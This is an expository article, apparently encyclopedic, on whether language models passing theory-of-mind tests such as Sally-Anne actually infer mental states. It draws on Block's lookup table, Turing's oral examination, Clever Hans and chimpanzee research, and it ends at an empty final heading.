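# Imposter intelligence: passing tests of social understanding without inferring mental states

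## What theory-of-mind tests ask, and what passing without inference means

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Psychologists test it by presenting short stories or puppet plays and asking what a character thinks or will do. They designed most of these tests for children. Computer scientists now give the same stories, and many new ones, to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are trained on very large amounts of text. The models often score well. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that recent models scored close to perfect on Strange Stories, a test in which the reader has to use the situation, not just the words, to work out what a speaker means.

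A score on a theory-of-mind test counts right answers but doesn't show how the system reached them. The system may have worked out what a character saw and what she therefore believes, or it may have relied on the wording of the question or a resemblance to stories in its training text. Imposter intelligence is performance that looks like an ability from outside but comes from a process without the structure that ability is supposed to have. A system that passed by using such cues, without working out anyone's beliefs, would be an example.

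### A chimpanzee and some bananas

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) paper about an ape. They used it to mean attributing states such as wanting, knowing and believing to oneself and to other creatures. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They wanted to know whether the ape had such a theory at all, and left the question of how good it was for later.

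Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling, lay outside the bars, or lay behind a box (full of cement blocks in one tape). The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give the answer away. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes were on the problem with the cement blocks.

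Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah took the actor to want the banana and to know how to get it, but they considered other ways she could have chosen the right photograph. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, which they ruled out because every object appeared in every scene. She might have recognised a familiar sequence, having spent her life reaching for things and climbing on them, and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have chosen what she herself would do in the actor's place. Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the term "theory of mind" in the same paper, conceded that the experiment could not distinguish among the remaining explanations.

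Several philosophers who commented on the paper saw that the test needed a character with a false belief. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, credit Daniel Dennett among others with the point. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches someone hunt for food. The observer can expect the hunter to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the hunter believes. As long as the hunter's belief is true, the belief and the world lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction cannot show which of them the observer used. They lead to different predictions only when the belief is false. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested much the same thing, proposing that Sarah see someone turn the key while the actor is not looking, or sneak the box away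 behind a screen.

### The Sally-Anne task

In a false-belief task, the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes, not on how things are. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first such test for children in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out of the room. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted it for autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, and their version became the standard one.

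The test uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, even though the child knows the marble is in the box.

Besides the belief question, the experimenter checks that the child knows which doll is which, because a child who has mixed up Sally and Anne can be right about either only by luck. The experimenter also asks two control questions: where is the marble really, and where was it at the beginning?

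The memory question (where was it at the beginning?) rules out forgetting as the explanation for a failure, since a child who has forgotten the basket can't name it, whatever she understands about Sally. The reality question rules out a pass by a child who missed Anne moving the marble and answers "the basket" only because she thinks the marble is still there. A child who gets both right has followed the story, but the controls don't show how she used it to reach her answer about Sally.

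In the 1985 study, every child answered the control questions correctly. At least 85% of the children in each of the typically developing and Down's syndrome groups also answered the belief question correctly, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. The other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. Psychologists have argued ever since about what the autistic children's result means. In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) describe the old conclusion that autistic people lack a theory of mind as increasingly doubtful, partly because it relied on tests that prompt the subject with an explicit question.

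Passing the Sally-Anne test also takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. To separate these general demands from the difficulty of reasoning about beliefs, Debbie Zaitchik devised the false-photograph task in 1990. In the version described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. Nobody in this story has a false belief, but the child still has to keep the ball's old location separate from its new one. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their failure on the Sally-Anne test may have little to do with understanding minds. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the Sally-Anne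 test, which does suggest a specific difficulty with beliefs.

Bloom and German saw passing as a different matter from failing, and wrote that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be "big news". That is fair for a two-year-old, but it assumes that the test-taker has no easier way to get the answer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) takes two criteria for a valid test from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti: the task must force the subject to separate another's mental state from its own knowledge, and the experimenter must be able to rule out lower-level processes, such as associative learning or keyword matching, as explanations of a correct answer. The Sally-Anne test meets the first criterion by design, but whether it meets the second depends on who takes it. Keyword matching is an unlikely explanation when a four-year-old who has never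 heard of Sally passes, but it is much more plausible for a system whose training text probably included the literature on the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that tests valid for people can establish a theory of mind in a language model.

Some items go further than Sally-Anne. A second-order item asks for a belief about a belief. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (Williams, Fiore and Jentsch, 2022) describes a variant in which an onlooker, Grace, sees everything, and the child has to say what Grace thinks Sally thinks. Because Grace is right about Sally, a child who forgot about Grace and just reported Sally's belief would still pass. The two answers would differ if, for example, Sally peeped through the keyhole without Grace noticing. Faux pas items are about tactless remarks. In one, a guest tells his host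 that the curtains are hideous, unaware that she has just bought them. The reader is asked whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and whether the guest knew the curtains were new, and so has to keep track of both the guest's ignorance and the host's feelings.

### From what Sally saw to what she will do

The test is meant to draw out a particular piece of reasoning, which has four steps.

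1. Sally saw the marble go into the basket and did not see it leave.
2. She therefore believes that it is in the basket.
3. She wants her marble.
4. She will look in the basket.

Mental-state inference means working out what an agent believes or wants from what it has seen, heard and done, and using that to predict what it will do. Unlike a memorised answer, an inferred prediction takes account of a change at any step in the reasoning. If Sally watched through the window as the marble was moved, she believes it is in the box and will look there. The same is true if a friend told her about the move. If she came back for her coat, the marble's location no longer matters.

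The chain can even lead to an answer that the test marks wrong. Gurney and colleagues observe that Sally may know Anne well and have expected the theft, in which case she has a true belief and will look in the box. The textbook answer is right only if Sally suspects nothing, which nearly every reader assumes.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other. Bennett argued this against Premack and Woodruff, who thought an animal might grasp another's purposes without inferring what the other knows. In his view, behaviour shows what someone thinks only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa. For example, someone who believes the marble is in the basket won't look there if they don't want it. The Sally-Anne task avoids this problem because Sally obviously wants her marble. It varies belief while holding desire fixed, so a good score is little evidence that a system could work out what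 a person wants.

A subject may also have only part of the chain. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or away. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had been away. They took account of who had seen what, about two years before children usually pass the Sally-Anne test. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work with chimpanzees and found solid evidence that the animals understand what others see, know and are trying to do, but no evidence at that date that they understand false beliefs. A machine might also infer only part of this, for example by keeping accurate track of who was in the room and guessing the rest.

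### Two senses of "simulation"

People who doubt that language models have a theory of mind often say the models merely simulate one. *Noosemia* (2025) says they may "convincingly simulate" the behaviour while lacking the architecture behind it in humans. Here "simulate" means imitate, as an actor imitates a surgeon.

In the study of human mindreading, "simulation" means nearly the opposite. Simulation theory is the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's situation. To predict what Sally will do, I imagine having seen only what she saw, ask myself where I would look, and predict that she will look there. The rival view, theory-theory, is that people apply general knowledge about minds, which on some accounts children build up much as scientists do, by trial and correction. To predict what Sally will do, I apply the generalisation that people who miss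 a change go on believing what they believed before. Premack and Woodruff's "empathy" reading of Sarah, on which she chose what she would do in the actor's place, was close to a simulation account. They noticed that this kind of account starts to rely on theory when the other person differs from oneself, since to act out a three-year-old one has to know what three-year-olds know.

Psychologists have not settled this dispute, and some suspect that both sides are partly right. In *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, Perner reported evidence against the idea that children solve the typical tasks by simulating, but held that simulation is virtually necessary in some cases. An imposter would count as one whichever account of human beings is true. Someone who simulates Sally has to restrict the simulation to what Sally saw, and someone who applies a theory has to include the same fact.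 Both reach the answer "the basket" by considering Sally's point of view, while an imposter reaches it without doing so.

### Imposter intelligence

van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give an everyday example of the gap between an act and its source. You hold a door open for a colleague. Perhaps you considered what she wanted and hoped to stay in her good graces, or perhaps you always hold doors. Neither she nor a bystander could tell which. Theory of mind produced the act in the one case and habit in the other, and the distinction lies wholly in the mechanism.

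The worry that a system could pass tests of social understanding without inferring mental states is older than the phrase "imposter intelligence". Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used the phrase as a section title in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a paper about neural networks in general, after comparing two small networks that draw the same picture by very different internal means. Their examples include arithmetic, board games and pictures of hands. Applying the phrase to social understanding extends its meaning, and it is not a standard term in research on theory of mind, but the extension is natural. Kumar and colleagues object to networks that handle one concept with many disconnected pieces, so that counting bricks and counting apples would use separate machinery. The social counterpart would be a system with one learned response for marbles in baskets,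 another for letters in drawers, and nothing shared between them that amounted to "she didn't see it move".

The original sense of imposter intelligence is in one respect stricter than the social case needs. The imposter described by Kumar and colleagues gives the right output for every possible input, so no test of its behaviour could expose it. A language model that passes the Sally-Anne test by matching it to old examples would presumably fail on some item that nobody has yet tried. Both fit the definition, but detecting them takes different evidence.

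The definition concerns the structure of the process that produces the system's answers. Although the word "imposter" suggests deceit, the system need not be trying to fool anyone. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious or has beliefs of its own.

Learning from statistical patterns does not by itself make a language model an imposter, because how a model was trained does not settle what it learned. *Noosemia* comes close to the opposite conclusion when it describes language models as relying entirely on pattern recognition and statistical regularities, in contrast to "genuine mental-state modeling". But a network trained on millions of stories about people could in principle learn to keep track of what each person has seen. Kumar and colleagues themselves allow that larger models may come to replace scattered tricks with a single general procedure. Whether a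 given model has done so for beliefs is a question of fact about that model.

Three questions remain. The first is whether a system could do well across a wide range of social tests without inferring anyone's beliefs. A lookup table for a single story is easy to imagine, but there are so many possible stories that a set of tricks large enough to cover them might be harder to build than the inference it replaces. The second is how anyone could identify such a system, since the obvious evidence is the test score in doubt. The third is whether it matters if a system is an imposter. It may make no difference to someone who only uses the system in situations like those in its training, but it could matter a good deal to someone who relies on the system to judge what a patient has understood in circumstances unlike any story in its training.

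## Why the same answers can come from different processes

A test score can't reveal the process that produced it, for a reason that isn't specific to minds or machines.

1. A test puts a finite number of questions to a system.
2. For any finite set of questions, more than one process will give all the right answers.
3. So a perfect score does not show which process produced it.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and doesn't show which is right. Suppose a tester writes ten stories on the Sally-Anne pattern. A system that works out what each character saw will get all ten right. So will a system that names whichever container the story mentions first, or one that has stored the ten stories with their answers. A system could also follow a behaviour rule, such as "people look for things where they left them", which predicts behaviour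 from circumstances without mentioning mental states.

An eleventh story, in which Sally watches the move through the window, can distinguish the systems, because the one that always names the first container gets it wrong. Such an item is diagnostic because a surface cue (here, the order in which the story mentions the containers) and mental-state inference lead to different answers. But someone could add a special case for windows, and the system would then get all eleven right.

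Different processes can produce the same answers on any test, so a pass doesn't prove which process produced it. A pass can still make one explanation much more likely than another. A driving examiner who watches a candidate for forty minutes can't rule out that he has memorised the test route, but that doesn't make driving tests worthless.

### An oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing already faced the complaint that a machine might produce the right words for the wrong reasons. A year earlier, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He dismissed the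 artificial signalling of feelings as "an easy contrivance".

Turing answered that examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether someone understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing took Jefferson's phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which the machine switches on at the right moment. He doubted that Jefferson would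 use it of a machine that could keep up answers like these.

The examiner chooses each question based on the last answer, so the machine can't prepare for a fixed list. The examiner asks only a few questions, but the machine has to be ready for any he might ask. An examiner could treat the Sally-Anne story the same way, asking what Sally will think when she finds the basket empty, or whether Anne will be surprised to see her look there. A system that had only learnt to name the first container would soon be unable to answer.

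How much the chance to ask questions helps depends on the examiner. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), undergraduates chatted by text for up to five minutes with either a person or an AI system and then said which it was. Other students from the same population only read the transcripts. The students who asked the questions were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the language model GPT-4o was instructed to write casually and make spelling mistakes, readers judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people. Judges tended to cite tone, personality and informality as reasons for their verdicts. The study is weak evidence against Turing, since the students were trying to spot a person and not to find out whether anyone understood a sonnet, but it does show that being able to ask searching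 questions helps little when examiners don't ask them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tried to show that even a perfect examiner could fail. He argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This is a generous version of the test because it covers questions that are never asked as well as those that are.

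Block's machine takes its replies from recorded conversations. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is very large but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth.

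This machine would pass the examination on the sonnet because its programmers have already written a reply to the question about Mr Pickwick and to every question the examiner considered but did not ask. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. He compared it to a man called Jones, who looks like a chess genius until someone finds out that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

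Block argued that the same is not true of every computer, even though people program them all. In his view, a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with its own replies. When Block's machine makes a pun, however, a programmer has already thought of that pun and put it on the tape as an answer to that very remark.

A table of this kind would handle every Sally-Anne story and every follow-up question. It would contain the sentence "she'll look in the basket" in a vast number of entries, but looking up an answer would never involve inferring that Sally missed the move.

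### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 such strings.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and leaving them out shrinks the table considerably, but not enough to make it feasible. Block started from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed, by his own account arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. Five such sentences, or 100 words, could then come in 10^75 versions, which is fewer than the atoms in the universe but still far more than any memory could hold. An hour's conversation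 of 100 sentences could come in 10^1500. Shrinking the vocabulary doesn't make the table feasible either. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on giant lookup tables, considers conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in Basic English, a simplified English with only 850 words. That makes 850^200 possibilities, or roughly 10^586.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. That is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't help someone who suspects an actual language model of being an imposter, because real computers have limited memory. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) applies the point to people, arguing that the human mind is not a lookup table because it can hold such conversations and no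 feasible table could. The same reasoning applies to any model that keeps giving good answers across a wide enough range of new conversations.

Block also suggested smaller versions. Conversations that start the same way can share their openings, like branches of a tree. People get bored and misread things, so a machine that only had to match them wouldn't need a perfect reply to everything. It might combine a few such trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that posed as a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If you mentioned your father, for example, it might ask what else comes to mind when you think of him. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to this kind of move and insists that the table must be exhaustive and not some "vaguely imagined set of tricks". He has a point. An exhaustive table is certain to pass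 because it holds a reply to everything, but nobody can know whether a set of tricks would pass until someone produces it.

For a real language model, though, the bag of tricks is the possibility to worry about. A model that can't store every reply but still answers well over a wide range has to reuse what it stores. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a programmer who needs the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100, and who can either store all 10,000 answers or write a short routine that calculates each one. If the memory is too small for 10,000 entries, the programmer can't store the full table, but doesn't have to use the method taught in schools either, because other methods also save space. Kumar and colleagues cite research that found one such method in Anthropic's model Claude. To add 36 and 59, the model relied partly on a rule of thumb that a number near 40 plus a number near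 50 comes to about 92.

Rules of thumb can also answer false-belief questions. The rule "If a character leaves before the object moves, name the old place" takes up almost no memory and covers any number of stories about marbles, letters and chocolate. A system could add rules for exceptions, such as when the character sees the move through a window or hears about it in a call from a friend, and the whole set would still be far smaller than Block's table.

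Limited memory rules out a complete table of replies but not a patchwork of partial rules, though it counts somewhat against one. Sally can learn about the move in endless ways, and a patchwork needs a separate rule for each, whereas a system that infers what she knows only has to keep track of whether she has found out. The wider the range of unfamiliar stories a system handles, the less plausible a patchwork becomes. Nobody has worked out at what point inference needs less memory than a patchwork.

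Some researchers would deal with the problem by making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs a system can give by the memory it uses. A table of m entries with b bits each scores log2(m)/(mb), so a table of 1,024 ten-bit entries scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables score even lower. Block anticipated such proposals and pointed out that anyone who adds an efficiency condition has already agreed that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent. The measure also gives the same score to any two systems with the same number of possible outputs and the same memory use, however differently they work inside.

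### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two systems of this kind. Each is a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Given every position, both networks produce the same picture of a skull. A researcher can therefore check each network's answer to every possible input, which is impossible with a language model.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose the images they liked from a set of fifteen, and the software produced variations on them. The site set no target. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, then something like a face, and only later the skull. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same layout, gave it random weights (the strengths of the connections between its units), and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the skull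 too. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error.

They then looked at what each unit contributed. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetrical until the final layer, and the earlier layers are a jumble of patterns that look little like a skull.

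The two networks differed most clearly when Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions and almost always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they also published the full set and say that their choices are representative.

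This is probably because the bred network stores the skull's symmetry once and uses it for both halves, while the trained network learned the two halves separately. But compactness alone doesn't guarantee the better arrangement. Kumar and colleagues note that the most compact possible description of the skull might leave out what allows the jaw to widen or an eye to wink.

How far this carries over to language models is much less clear. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have similar internal disorder, and they conclude that the models show behaviour "suggestive" of it. GPT-3, released in 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 handles both. They say that it may have acquired one general procedure for adding, or that it may just have patches for more cases. They also cite studies of a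 model trained on the board game Othello. The model kept track of the board, but it did so through many narrow rules about particular squares.

They don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent turns out like this, or that Picbreeder is a better way to train one. Their two networks also differ in more than the training method, since only one had a target. In a 2011 experiment, researchers gave Picbreeder's evolutionary software a fixed picture to reproduce, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so the target may matter more than gradient descent does.

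A network trained to draw only one skull gains nothing from learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model is trained on countless stories in which a character misses something, so it could gain a lot by handling them all in the same way. Kumar and colleagues think that a network trained on trillions of skulls might develop a single representation of symmetry, or might only add more patches and make fewer errors, and they leave the experiment to others. Their result shows that two real networks of the same size can agree on every input and still work very differently, but not how often that happens in language models.

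### An April Fool's paper

*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) is a satirical paper claiming that a model called ToM and GeRRI surpasses theory-of-mind tests for three-year-olds, and that this strongly supports theory of mind in AI. Its conclusion describes it as an "April Fool's submission" meant to expose gaps in the way AI researchers study theory of mind.

The model does have a design, at least on paper. It keeps hypotheses about what someone else believes and revises them as that person acts, using Bayes' rule:

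P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis about the person's mental state and D is what the person has done. To take an invented example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to Sally believing the marble is in the basket and believing it is in the box, and a 90% probability to people going where they believe an object is. If Sally walks to the basket, the probability that she believes the marble is there rises from 50% to 90%. The model stacks such estimates to represent beliefs about beliefs. It does this in a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and is trained by gradient descent on simulated false-belief scenarios.

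The paper reports that the model performed about as well as three-year-olds in 100 trials of each task. Three-year-olds usually fail the Sally-Anne test. The paper gives no accuracy figures, and there is no reason to treat the results as real.

The spoof complements Block's table because it has the opposite weakness. Its equations describe the kind of inference a sceptic would hope to find, but they show what the designers intended, not necessarily what a trained network does. A network trained on simulated Sally-Anne stories might reduce its error by learning to name the first container, and it would get full marks on the Sally-Anne test.

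In the serious part of the paper, its last page, Alon and colleagues complain that false-belief tasks cover only a small part of social ability, and that skill at recognising patterns can be mistaken for structured understanding. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around him. They recommend replacing written stories with live, changing social situations. Turing made a similar case for the oral examination.

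### Matching answers or matching computations

Researchers can agree on a study's results and still disagree about whether a model has a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of the phrase. Some people mean that the model makes the same judgements about mental states as humans do, while others mean that it reaches those judgements by the same computation.

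Hu and colleagues put this in symbols. People observe actions A and arrive at mental states M by some computation f, while a model observes the same actions and arrives at M′ by f′. M′ has to equal M for the model to match human behaviour, and f′ has to equal f for it to match human computation. Some researchers claim more specifically that f is a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which people run backwards to get from an action to a belief. A model that used the same theory in the same way would match both human computation and human behaviour, but a model that matched human answers might do so by a different computation.

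The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it in people. If having theory of mind means matching the behaviour of people who have it, GPT-4 had it on these tasks at the level of a six-year-old. But the score doesn't show whether GPT-4 inferred mental states to reach its answers, which is what matters if the term refers to the computation.

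Hu and colleagues use an example to show that Kosinski's two options are not the only ones. Psychologists test whether an animal or a child recognises itself by putting a red dot on its forehead and showing it a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own forehead passes. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass too, but it doesn't follow that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

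They find that most of the positive claims about language models rest on matching human answers, while most of the negative ones rest on altered test items meant to test whether the model gets its answers in a human way. Both can be true. This difference explains much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. An altered item still tests behaviour, and if people can answer it and the model can't, then the model doesn't match human behaviour either. The critics also treat the pattern of failures as evidence about the process, and someone who accepts both definitions can still dispute that inference.

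Hu and colleagues think that researchers should test whether a model uses the same computation as humans. Taken strictly, that requires more than ruling out imposter intelligence, and psychologists have not settled what the human computation is. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. A language model might likewise work out what Sally believes from what she saw, using steps that no human brain uses. It would not match the human computation, but it would not be an imposter, because its prediction would still depend on what Sally believes.

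## Reading behaviour or reading minds in animals and infants

Psychologists faced imposter intelligence long before computer scientists did. Animals and infants can't explain their answers, so a subject that seems to understand someone may only have learnt which sights go with which behaviour. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse who lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, calculate, read, spell and recognise musical notes. Hans was also said to know coins, playing cards and the calendar. He gave most of his answers by tapping his right forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer.

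In the reading test, Hans saw a card with a number on it and had to tap that number. He was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial to rule out tiredness or a bad mood as the cause of the failures. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the same sums knowing the answers.

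Hans did a little better on the calendar, naming the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four days. Pfungst reports that when he moved on to more remote dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

Hans was evidently getting his answers from people, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out how. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. An earlier series with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because Hans kept straining to see round them. In 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had managed it, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse couldn't see, and on that count Hans answered correctly about half the time without seeing anyone.

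Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Von Osten made these movements without meaning to, and so did the other people who could get answers from the horse. Even people who watched Pfungst closely as he worked with Hans noticed the movements only if they knew what to look for.

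Pfungst then used the signal to produce wrong answers. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until he had counted 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. They are strong evidence that Hans was following the signal, because the signalled answer differed from the correct one.

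As long as the questioner knew the answer, Clever Hans scored about as well as a horse that could really add. He was very good at reading people, in a sense, since he responded to movements that human observers missed. But he could follow the rule he used, "keep tapping until the head goes up", without any idea that the questioner was thinking of a number. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for the similar way that neural networks pick up cues.

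### The logical problem

A head movement has nothing to do with arithmetic, so Pfungst could change one without changing the other. Mental states are harder to separate from the cues that go with them, because anyone trying to work out what a person sees or knows has to use that person's gaze, posture and movements as evidence.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, turned this into an objection to most experiments on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything...*, extended the criticism to animals in general. Philosophers call it the logical problem. Suppose a chimpanzee has watched a rival face some food and now predicts that he will go for it. It could get there in two ways:

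- He faced the food, so he will go for it.
- He faced the food, so he saw it and knows where it is, so he will go for it.

A chimpanzee could predict what a rival will do by following a behaviour rule or by inferring the rival's mental state. Both methods start from the same observation and end with the same prediction. Even a chimpanzee that reads minds has to notice which way the rival was facing before it can infer what he saw, so for any successful inference of this kind there is a behaviour rule that would have given the same prediction.

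Hare, Call and Tomasello tried to show that chimpanzees understand seeing and knowing by making them compete for food. They put a subordinate and a dominant animal on opposite sides of an empty room, behind doors that could open a little for looking or all the way for entering. An experimenter hid food between them, and the subordinate then got a head start. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant hadn't watched the experimenter hide it. In other conditions, the experimenter moved the food or a different dominant came in to compete. Povinelli and Vonk argued that a behaviour rule predicts all these results.

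| What happened | Mental-state inference | Behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant watched the experimenter hide the food | He knows where it is, so stay away | He was facing the food when it went there, so stay away |
| The dominant watched, but missed a later move | He doesn't know where it is now, so go | He wasn't facing the food when it went where it is now, so go |
| One dominant watched, and another came in to compete | This one doesn't know, so go | This one wasn't there and facing the food, so go |

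Each new condition rules out a simpler rule. The third, for example, rules out "stay away if any dominant was watching". But a slightly more specific rule still fits, and Povinelli and Vonk expected this to go on for ever: "Control will chase control with no end in sight". They thought natural situations such as competing for food were the worst ones to use, because evolution is most likely to have given chimpanzees specialised rules for them.

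Povinelli and Vonk suggested that a chimpanzee follows general rules about behaviour, grouping pursed lips and bristling hair under a category such as "threat display" and knowing that charging and hitting tend to follow. This generality matters because defenders of chimpanzee mindreading often argued that it is simpler to credit the animal with one understanding of minds than with a long list of learned reactions. Povinelli and Vonk replied that a mindreading chimpanzee would need the behavioural categories as well as concepts of mental states, so the mindreading explanation is the more complicated one.

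Call and Tomasello disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough* that chimpanzees clearly don't just learn "mindless behavioral rules". The food-competition results have held up reasonably well. According to *Vicarious representation*, researchers disputed the version in which the subordinate chooses between food visible to both animals and food only it can see, but later replicated it with better controls. Replication doesn't answer the logical problem, though, because Povinelli and Vonk were disputing what the result means.

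A better reply is that simplicity starts to favour mindreading once there are enough different signs and responses. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed that researchers look for an "intervening variable" between what an animal observes and what it does, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes this as the closest thing to a proposal that both sides could accept. Suppose a chimpanzee can tell in five ways that a rival has seen some food, and can respond in five ways, such as waiting or hiding. Separate rules could need up to 25 links from signs to responses, while a single internal state that all five signs switch on and all five responses depend on needs only ten.

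Povinelli and Vonk accepted that some imaginable set of results would favour mental states on grounds like these, but said that the actual results from chimpanzees didn't. They added that the state in the middle might be a behavioural category, such as "has had a clear line to the food". It might be, but if the state responds to every sign of seeing and produces all the behaviour that a concept of seeing would produce, it is hard to say what the animal lacks.

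Their argument also raises a problem when applied to people. We cannot observe each other's beliefs directly, so some behaviour rule could in principle account for any single prediction one person makes about another. Povinelli and Vonk assumed that humans attribute mental states, and thought this habit leads us to see the same ability in chimpanzees. They acknowledged, however, that researchers studying infants and children face a similar problem.

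### Learning what a blindfold does

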